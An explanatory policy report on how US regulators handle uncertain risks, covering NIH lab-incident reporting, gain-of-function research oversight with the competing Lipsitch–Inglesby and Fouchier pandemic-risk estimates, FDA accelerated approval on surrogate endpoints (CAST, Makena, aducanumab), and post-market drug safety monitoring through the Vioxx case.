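In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its rules on genetically modified organisms with a policy covering nearly all biomedical laboratory research that might endanger human health. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH funding, including projects paid for by others. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

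Institutions would have to report every incident at levels 3 and 4 to NIH, including potential exposures. At level 2 they would report infections, incidents that required pathogen-specific treatment, and releases that could endanger the community, but could handle many minor incidents themselves. They would post all their incident reports online, including those that NIH does not receive, according to NIH's (2026) summary of the changes. On NIH's (2026) draft reporting form, which lists inactivation failure as a category, institutions would give each incident's root cause. This should make it easier to spot the pattern that GAO had to piece together.

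Publishing the reports would help laboratories learn from one another's mistakes, but it may also discourage staff from reporting incidents that would embarrass their institution. The policy would also add some kinds of incident to those reported to NIH and drop others, so a change in the number of reports after it takes effect would not show whether laboratories had become safer.

The Select Agent Program has separately proposed a form for anyone who finds an unregistered select agent, such as the smallpox vials. Comments are due by 9 November. The broader NIH policy would not apply to companies that take no NIH money, so a private laboratory could still work at level 3 with an unlisted pathogen under limited federal oversight.

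## Oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous

A set of American policies, separate from the laboratory safety rules for working with pathogens, governs whether certain experiments should happen at all. These policies concern "gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus or other organism a new or stronger property. Much of this work is benign. Rozell notes in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, for example, that researchers use it to increase vaccine yields. The dispute is about a small number of projects that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. An altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, and nobody knows how likely that is.

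### From two influenza studies to a funding pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Both teams had made versions that spread more easily among mammals. They hoped to find warning signs that health officials could look for in natural viruses, according to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

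The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that two papers omit details that would let others repeat the experiments. The work was already finished, so limiting publication was the only control left. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause similar work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board (NSABB, 2012) reviewed revised versions that March, and both papers came out later that year.

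In October 2014, after that summer's accidents with anthrax, bird flu and smallpox, the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. About 18 NIH projects may have fit this description. During the pause, NSABB was to advise on a formal study of the risks and benefits (NSABB, 2015).

### Two estimates 40 million times apart

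That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), who supported the pause, published an estimate of the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads widely and by the number of people a pandemic would kill. At a symposium the same month, Fouchier said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". In January he published his own numbers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*.

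| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory per year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both, per laboratory per year | 0.01–0.1% | 2.5–30 in a trillion | 40 million |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million–1.4 billion | No figure | |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory per year | 2,000–1.4 million | 0.00004–0.04, if the death tolls on the left are right | 40 million |

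Lipsitch and Inglesby give 2 million as their lowest death toll, but this seems to be a mistake. They assume that 24 per cent of 7 billion people catch the virus and 1 per cent of those die, which makes about 17 million deaths. Their figure of 2,000 expected deaths also requires a toll of roughly 17 million.

Both sides began with the same American records, which showed four infections in level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. Fouchier noted that none of these involved a virus, so he started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then divided that rate by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. With ten people working there, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

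He further divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker should give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He calculated that an infection with onward spread would occur less than once every 33 billion years.

The chance of spread therefore accounts for more of the gap than the chance of infection. Much of the disagreement comes from three round numbers, two factors of 100 and one of 10. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of 400 instead of 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had an exact figure for how well individual precautions work, but he considered his assumptions conservative.

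In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of ten arbitrary. They also used the rule of three to show that no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15 per cent a year, nearly as high as the one they had used. They argued that Fouchier had partly counted the protection from vaccines and drugs twice, because many workers in the original records already had it. Even prompt treatment would probably make a vaccinated worker only five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. In the recent CDC accidents, staff had sent material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly thought it was safe, so good cabinets and vaccinated staff would not have protected the people who received it.

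Fouchier's multiplication also treats his safeguards as independent, but a single unnoticed infection would defeat several at once. Rozell cites an estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of laboratory escapes would go undetected. Suppose one infection in 20 goes unnoticed, so the worker receives neither drugs nor quarantine. Suppose also that vaccination alone makes that worker 40 per cent less infectious, which is Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess. The average chance of spread across all 20 infections is then about 300 times Fouchier's figure, even if he is right about the other 19.

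Fouchier's estimate is the less credible of the two because a risk of once in 33 billion years would require theft, mislabelled samples and unnoticed infections all to be almost impossible. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may well be too high for a laboratory like his, and they said that extra precautions could lower it. Fouchier later called the question of how to adjust for such precautions "the key challenge in this debate" in a response to another critic, *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015).

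Fouchier also argued that nature is far more dangerous than laboratories, since influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years. That comparison depends on which estimate of laboratory risk is right. Rozell cites a count of at least 42 laboratories worldwide working with the relevant viruses. If all of them did such experiments, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply a 0.4 to 4 per cent chance of a laboratory pandemic each year, compared with about 3 per cent for a natural one.

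Experience is unlikely to show soon how large the risk is. To rule out a 0.1 per cent annual risk of each laboratory causing a pandemic, those 42 laboratories would have to work for about 70 years without causing one. Ruling out a 0.01 per cent risk would take about 700 years.

The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of the research. Fouchier thought that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that, if so, the experiments were also a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people, and identifying those viruses had been a main reason for doing the work. Fouchier maintained that scientists could still learn from ferrets how viruses travel through the air. That is a reasonable defence of the work as basic science, but a weaker case for an immediate benefit to public health.

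### What the government's study could estimate

NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to independently assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research (NSABB, 2016). The study's leader described what the study could and could not do in a February 2016 presentation, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016).

Gryphon could estimate how much a change to a virus would raise or lower the risk, because the unknown accident rate largely cancels out when the altered virus is compared with the unaltered one. If a change doubles the chance that an accident causes an outbreak and makes the outbreak ten times deadlier, the risk rises twentyfold.

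Gryphon could not rigorously estimate the absolute risk, because most laboratory accidents begin with human error and it found very little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. It had to borrow error rates from other industries.

The study also had no agreed limit on risk to compare its results with, and better data on accidents would not supply one. A twentyfold increase in a tiny risk might be acceptable, and work on an unaltered virus might already be too dangerous. Casagrande thought much of the disagreement was about how much risk was acceptable to begin with, and asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on some altered strains while still funding work on natural ones that posed more risk.

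### Three projects reviewed

In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review framework run by the Department of Health and Human Services. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens made more transmissible or virulent that were likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that the definition excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous.

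The funding agency, usually NIH, decided which proposals might fit this definition and referred them to a departmental panel. The panel advised, and the agency made the final funding decision. In its first few years the panel reviewed only three projects.

The small number of referrals could mean that few projects qualified for review or that NIH referred too few. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that it had not classed a project on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan as covered research, because the viruses had not been shown to infect people. A review could have examined whether an altered version might do so. In effect, NIH had to judge how dangerous a project was to decide whether it met the definition of covered research and should be reviewed.

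Critics wanted a more open process. Inglesby and Lipsitch's *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020) called for the government to publish reviews in advance and for senior officials to approve the experiments. Many researchers worried more about an overly broad definition. Rozell notes that viruses such as influenza often gain new functions by natural mutation in ordinary laboratory work, and that scientists can't reliably predict which genetic changes will make a virus more dangerous.

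### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy that combined the framework with older rules on research that could be misused. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. According to a report carried by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026), agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

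The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Second, it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The ban covers any harmful biological agent, not just those on a list.

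Research that might meet this definition can still receive funding if a new review body finds that it does not. Reviewers therefore have to distinguish a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome from a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but the policy gives no figure for either. Under the policy, reviewers should also weigh the possible benefits for new medicines and vaccines, which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban. The old dispute might easily return over the meaning of "could", since Fouchier considered the danger from his own experiments negligible.

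Researchers must first state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and their institution must certify the answer. If the proposal might be covered, a local committee helps write a risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The new body, a single panel of officials and outside experts for the whole government, then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.

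The panel may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say are not covered. Its auditors can only offer a second opinion about a probability, whereas checkers in Gujarat could measure a factory's emissions again. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties give researchers and institutions a strong reason to send doubtful projects for review or to avoid such research.

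The policy leaves a gap for privately funded work. Universities that receive federal money must report such research each year, but companies that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks.

Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make the rules less clear (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Lipsitch said the policy could be too lax or too strict, 虎嗅网 reported, while the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research generally. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

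The new system was not yet fully working in early December 2026. The panel was due by 18 October. Guidance for institutions was due by 17 November under one part of the policy, though another part allows until mid-January. Neither the panel nor the guidance appears to have been announced. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that suspended projects will stay on hold until both are in place.

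### What reviewers can decide without an agreed estimate

A review panel can reject the riskier of two equally informative experiments even if its members disagree by a factor of millions about the chance of a pandemic. It can ask whether researchers could answer the same question with a weakened virus, or by removing a function instead of adding one. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that such experiments are justified only if safer methods can't provide the same benefits. Rozell also prefers reducing the hazard to relying on containment procedures, and reports that Kawaoka accepted that safer techniques could replace some of the work.

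The harder cases are experiments with important benefits and no safer substitute. If the panel set a limit of one expected death per laboratory per year, the same experiment would exceed it by a factor of at least 2,000 on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures and fall well below it on Fouchier's. The decision would depend on whose assumptions the panel accepted, and on whether researchers had to show that the work was safe or the government had to show that it was dangerous. Those choices are partly political, so there is good reason for a named senior official to make them and publish the reasons before the work begins. The 2026 policy requires the panel to name its members and report its recommendations once a year, but does not require it to publish them before the work begins.

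Some of the missing evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Casagrande called for direct research on human error in laboratories, which would improve estimates of how often workers become infected. It would also help to know how many infections go unnoticed, because the larger disagreement is about spread. Regular blood tests of laboratory workers could reveal some of these infections, but Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that many high-containment laboratories did not routinely do them.

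## Medicines approved on substitute measures of benefit

Researchers can test whether a medicine helps patients live longer, but they cannot run a trial to find out how often laboratory work would cause a pandemic. Testing a medicine this way can take years, however, and some of the people waiting for it will die first. Medicines regulators therefore sometimes approve a medicine based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, and require the manufacturer to show later that patients benefit. The United States has done this since 1992, long enough to check how often manufacturers produced the later evidence and what it showed.

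### What it takes to validate a surrogate

A surrogate can predict which patients will die and still mislead doctors about a treatment. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Let *T* be the outcome that matters, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment a patient received. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

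In words, once a doctor knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had tells the doctor nothing more about the outcome. All of the treatment's effect has to pass through the surrogate. (Prentice wrote the condition for death rates that change over time, as *Informed decision‐making* sets out, but the idea is the same.)

Suppose that, among 1,000 heart patients, those who often have extra heartbeats are more likely to die within a year, and that a drug suppresses the extra beats in most of them.

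| | Frequent extra beats | Few extra beats | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 900 patients, 10% die | 100 patients, 4% die | 94 |
| Drug, if Prentice's condition holds | 200 patients, 10% die | 800 patients, 4% die | 52 |
| Drug that also adds 6 points to everyone's risk | 200 patients, 16% die | 800 patients, 10% die | 112 |

In the last row, treated patients with few extra beats still do better than those with many, so the surrogate looks as reliable as before. But 18 more patients die with the drug than without it.

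To apply the test, researchers usually check that the treatment improves both the surrogate and the outcome, that the two are correlated, and that the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate (*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*). Loss of significance is weak evidence in a small trial, which may miss a real effect. Few surrogates are likely to capture everything a drug does, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

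Researchers now check a surrogate by comparing many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome fairly well. For cancer drugs, the fit is often poor. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the association between common surrogates and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

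Both methods need data on the true outcome, so nobody can validate a surrogate until some trials have run long enough to record the deaths or strokes it is supposed to predict. The validation also covers only the kinds of treatment in those trials, because a new kind of drug may affect patients through a different mechanism. Tests of new AI models face a similar limit.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

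When hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, doctors came to see extra beats from the heart's lower chambers as possible precursors of a fatal rhythm. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors then treated the beats for two decades without evidence that doing so helped. Their reasoning was sensible, since patients with many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress the beats.

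The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives figures for the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, and the 743 who took a placebo.

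The researchers stopped this comparison early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were 3.6 times as likely to die of a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9), which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Both drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart beat, and this can probably set off a fatal rhythm in a heart scarred by a heart attack.

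The surrogate had improved in the patients who went on to die. Counting heartbeats more precisely would not have revealed the danger, because the error was in the assumed link between the beats and the deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since become too cautious, withholding flecainide from people with heart conditions that the trial did not study.

### Early access in exchange for a later trial

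The FDA created accelerated approval during the HIV/AIDS crisis. *Modern Clinical Trials* recounts that it became clear then that patients with fatal diseases could not wait for conventional trials. For ordinary approval, a company must show that its drug benefits patients directly or improves a validated endpoint. For accelerated approval, which covers only serious or life-threatening conditions, it must show an effect on an endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to an ordinary one. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

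Neither Congress nor the FDA has defined "reasonably likely", according to the US health department inspector general's report *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). The FDA's drug centre approved 307 drugs through accelerated approval between 1992 and 2023.

The initial evidence is often thin. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 approved uses of cancer drugs that the FDA later converted to full approval. The typical first trial had 143 patients, and about two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 143 patients suffered could still occur in about 2 per cent of people, so many side effects may be found only through monitoring after the drug is on sale.

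### What the confirmatory trials found

Three recent studies followed cancer drugs after accelerated approval. Edward Cliff and colleagues presented the first at a conference of the American Association for Cancer Research, which summarised it in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The studies overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

| | Cliff and colleagues | Naci and colleagues | Tibau and colleagues |
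|---|---|---|---|
| Years of accelerated approval | 2013–17 | 2012–20 | 1992–2022 |
| Approved uses | 46 | 90 | 166 |
| Converted to regular approval | 63% | 57% | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Still under accelerated approval | 15% | 26% | 20% |

The FDA converted more approvals than had shown a clinical benefit. Cliff found that only 43 per cent of the 46 uses had shown such a benefit, so the agency must have converted at least nine without one. Naci and colleagues counted 51 conversions, of which 25 had evidence that patients lived longer. The other 26 rested on surrogates, so the FDA often used one surrogate to confirm another, such as a longer time before the tumour grew to confirm tumour shrinkage.

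A drug may help patients even if trials don't show that it extends survival. Patients with slow-growing cancers go on to other treatments, which blur the difference in survival between the trial groups, so Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life instead. But Tibau and colleagues found quality-of-life results for only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

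Many trials also ran late. In 2022 HHS OIG found that more than a third of the drug applications with unfinished trials had passed their original completion dates, four of them by more than five years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. Studies that the FDA orders after regular approval can stall too. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that by autumn 2025 the maker of Tavneos, approved in 2021 for rare autoimmune diseases, had enrolled 21 of the 300 patients planned for a safety study.

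When a confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years when it was not. Starting the trial early may not explain the difference, since companies may start sooner when they expect good results. Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs that extended survival converted faster (2.2 years compared with 3.7), so a long delay is weak evidence that a drug does not extend survival.

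### Makena: four years from failure to withdrawal

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. In the first trial, women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to test that.

The confirmatory trial was almost four times as large. Its 2019 results showed no significant effect on the babies' health or on premature birth. Makena therefore failed differently from the heart drugs, which did suppress extra beats, because its effect on the substitute measure, premature birth, did not reappear in the larger trial.

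A committee of outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw Makena, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer, Covis, asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) records that Covis agreed the trial had not verified a benefit, but argued that it had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and that some women at higher risk might still benefit. The drug centre looked for an effect in higher-risk groups and found none. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023.

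Covis could keep selling the drug throughout the dispute, so it had little reason to hurry. Its arguments about the trial population might have deserved consideration, but the question of which women to enrol should have been settled before the trial began.

### Aducanumab and a disputed surrogate

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, clears amyloid plaques, which are clumps of protein that build up in patients' brains. Its maker ran two identical trials to see whether the drug slowed mental decline. It stopped both early when an interim analysis suggested that the drug would not. The final data showed slower decline in one trial but not the other.

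The FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the successful trial was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. In 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval on a different basis, the drug's reduction of plaques. It had not asked the advisers to vote on whether this reduction was likely to predict a benefit. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

Officials who supported approval pointed out that, in the successful trial, plaque reduction correlated with better outcomes. The agency's statistical reviewer saw no compelling link. The reviewer had the better argument by Prentice's standard, because a correlation within one trial does not show that clearing plaques caused the improvement, and an identical trial had found no benefit.

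Later drugs have made the surrogate more credible. Lecanemab also clears plaques, and in 2023 the FDA converted its accelerated approval to regular approval after a confirmatory trial verified a benefit. Donanemab, a similar drug, won regular approval in 2024. The trials of these drugs support the link between clearing plaques and benefit to patients for this class of drugs, but they don't show that aducanumab works. Medicare restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in certain clinical trials, and in 2024 its maker stopped selling it and ended its confirmatory trial.

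A doubtful surrogate can also become a precedent. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, for a fatal muscle disease, because it slightly raised levels of a protein that patients lack. The agency's review team thought the increase too small to predict a benefit. The FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and a reviewer of one of them felt bound by the earlier decisions. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial, due in 2021, was still unfinished eight years after approval. However, HHS OIG found no comparable concerns about 21 of the 24 drugs it reviewed.

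### What changed after 2022

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The agency can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. Companies must report on progress about every 180 days.

*Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), FDA guidance that the agency still listed as a draft in May 2026, explains how it intends to use the first power. A trial counts as under way if it has started enrolling patients, has a suitably prompt completion date, and is progressing well enough to meet it. The FDA may insist on full enrolment where patients would be reluctant to risk a placebo once doctors could prescribe the drug. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases.

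The law also created an internal FDA council to keep decisions consistent. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

Two decisions from September 2026 suggest that the FDA enforces the conditions at least sometimes. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for a lung cancer drug after the FDA told them that they lacked the data for accelerated approval (Taylor, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi pull lung cancer filing after FDA pushback deals another blow*). The FDA also withdrew one use of another lung cancer drug, Zepzelca, because its confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). But the FDA had approved that use in 2020, so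 patients received the drug for six years based on a surrogate measure.

### The case for early access and the case against

Waiting for certainty can be the riskier choice for a patient with a fatal disease. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval has brought important drugs to market about three years sooner. One of these drugs was imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with a form of leukaemia. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, or about five months per patient.

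Critics reply that the gains came from very few drugs. Three approvals produced 68 per cent of those extra years. More than half of the patients took a drug for a use with no proven survival benefit, and about 17 per cent took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an estimated $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. Patients also suffer side effects, and many say they want to be sure a drug works before they take it.

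*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the more favourable finding that patients on most of the drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. But some of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so those who received the new drugs may have been healthier to begin with.

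The critics' figures support faster trials more strongly than they support abolishing the pathway. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the estimated cost per year of life fell to about $179,000. Patients would still have had the best drugs early and spent less time on the ones that didn't work.

### What makes provisional permission credible

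A regulator that approves a medicine on a surrogate measure needs a trial of the true outcome with a deadline, a criterion for failure agreed in advance, and the power to withdraw the approval. The trial should be recruiting before the approval takes effect, because afterwards patients have less reason to join and the company has less reason to finish. The FDA set a deadline for eteplirsen's trial but did not end the approval when the deadline passed.

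American law is still least specific about the failure criterion. The FDA can fix a trial's design and deadline, but if the trial fails, the agency may withdraw the drug and is not obliged to. Automatic withdrawal would sometimes remove effective drugs. Researchers often design a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of the expected size, so one in five trials of a drug that works as hoped would fail by chance. A reasonable compromise would be for permission to expire on a fixed date unless the trial has shown a benefit. The regulator could extend it once if the result was inconclusive, provided it published its reasons. The company would then have to justify keeping the drug on sale, whereas with Makena the FDA had to justify removing it.

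A regulator also has to be able to withdraw approval quickly enough to make a difference. Medicare's limits on coverage restricted the use of aducanumab more than any FDA action did, and a regulator without an insurer imposing such limits would have to rely on its own powers.

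## Finding the harms of medicines after they are sold

The trials companies run before approval are too small to reveal many side effects, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after they go on sale, using reports from doctors and patients, studies they order from companies, and health insurers' records. It took more than four years for this monitoring to get the painkiller Vioxx off the market, but about ten weeks to find a much rarer side effect of a Covid-19 vaccine.

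### What trials before approval miss

Under international guidance, about 1,500 people should have taken a medicine before it is approved for use lasting more than six months in conditions that aren't life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and 100 for a year, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995). Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. Even if none of the 100 patients treated for a year has a serious reaction, the true rate over that year could be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule of three.

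Trials can also miss a much more frequent harm if it looks like an ordinary illness. Suppose 1 per cent of patients would have a heart attack within a year anyway, and a drug raises this to 1.5 per cent. A one-year trial with 750 patients on the drug and 750 on a placebo would be expected to produce about 11 heart attacks in the drug group and seven or eight in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among a million users, the same drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

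The people in trials also differ from the people who later take the drug. Most patients treated for depression in ordinary outpatient practice would not have qualified for a typical antidepressant trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, and companies usually exclude pregnant women.

### Reports of suspected side effects

The oldest form of monitoring is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies tell the regulator about suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks for reports even when it is unclear whether the medicine was the cause, so a report records only a suspicion. The system is cheap, covers every medicine on the market, and can reveal problems that nobody thought to study.

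Most side effects are never reported to monitoring programmes. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with the reactions researchers had found by other means. A median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent (summarised in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*). Severe reactions often go unreported too. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

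### From reports to a signal

With millions of reports, regulators need a way to decide which ones deserve attention. A common method is to ask whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | All other side effects | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 498,000 | 500,000 |

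Liver failure accounts for 20 of the 1,000 reports about the new drug, or 2 per cent, and 2,000 of the 500,000 reports about other drugs, or 0.4 per cent. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, which is 5. Under a widely used rule of thumb, a combination of drug and reaction counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance according to a standard statistical test. The new drug and liver failure easily meet all three conditions.

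The table doesn't show how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported, so the ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. If doctors reported 6 per cent of cases, the 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. That would be about one in 300 users if 100,000 people took the drug, or one in 30,000 if 10 million did.

The ratio can also change when the danger doesn't. If a news story prompts doctors to report 40 more of the existing cases, the ratio rises to about 14. If instead patients send in 4,000 reports of nausea, which the drug also causes, liver failure falls to 0.4 per cent of the drug's reports, the ratio drops to 1 and the signal disappears. Regulators therefore use these ratios to choose what to investigate, and then need other data to find out whether the drug causes the harm and how often.

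Spontaneous reporting works best for rare and striking illnesses. A doctor will probably suspect a new medicine if a patient's skin starts to peel off, but has little reason to suspect one if an elderly patient with arthritis has a heart attack.

### Vioxx, 2000 to 2004

Merck launched Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach. In a trial called VIGOR, researchers gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The results, published in November 2000, confirmed the benefit for the stomach but also showed more heart attacks, with 17 on Vioxx and four on naproxen. The article left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which were in the FDA's files. With those included, the heart attack rate was about five times as high on Vioxx as on naproxen.

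Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true. But to account for a fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks, and even aspirin prevents only about a quarter to a third in people at high risk. There were so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference, but for Merck's explanation to be right, either chance had exaggerated it greatly or naproxen was far more protective than aspirin.

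Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled Merck's trials in the order their results came out. In the results available by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those in the comparison groups (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). This evidence seems strong enough to have justified restricting the high dose and running a placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk, but nobody completed such a trial while Vioxx was on sale.

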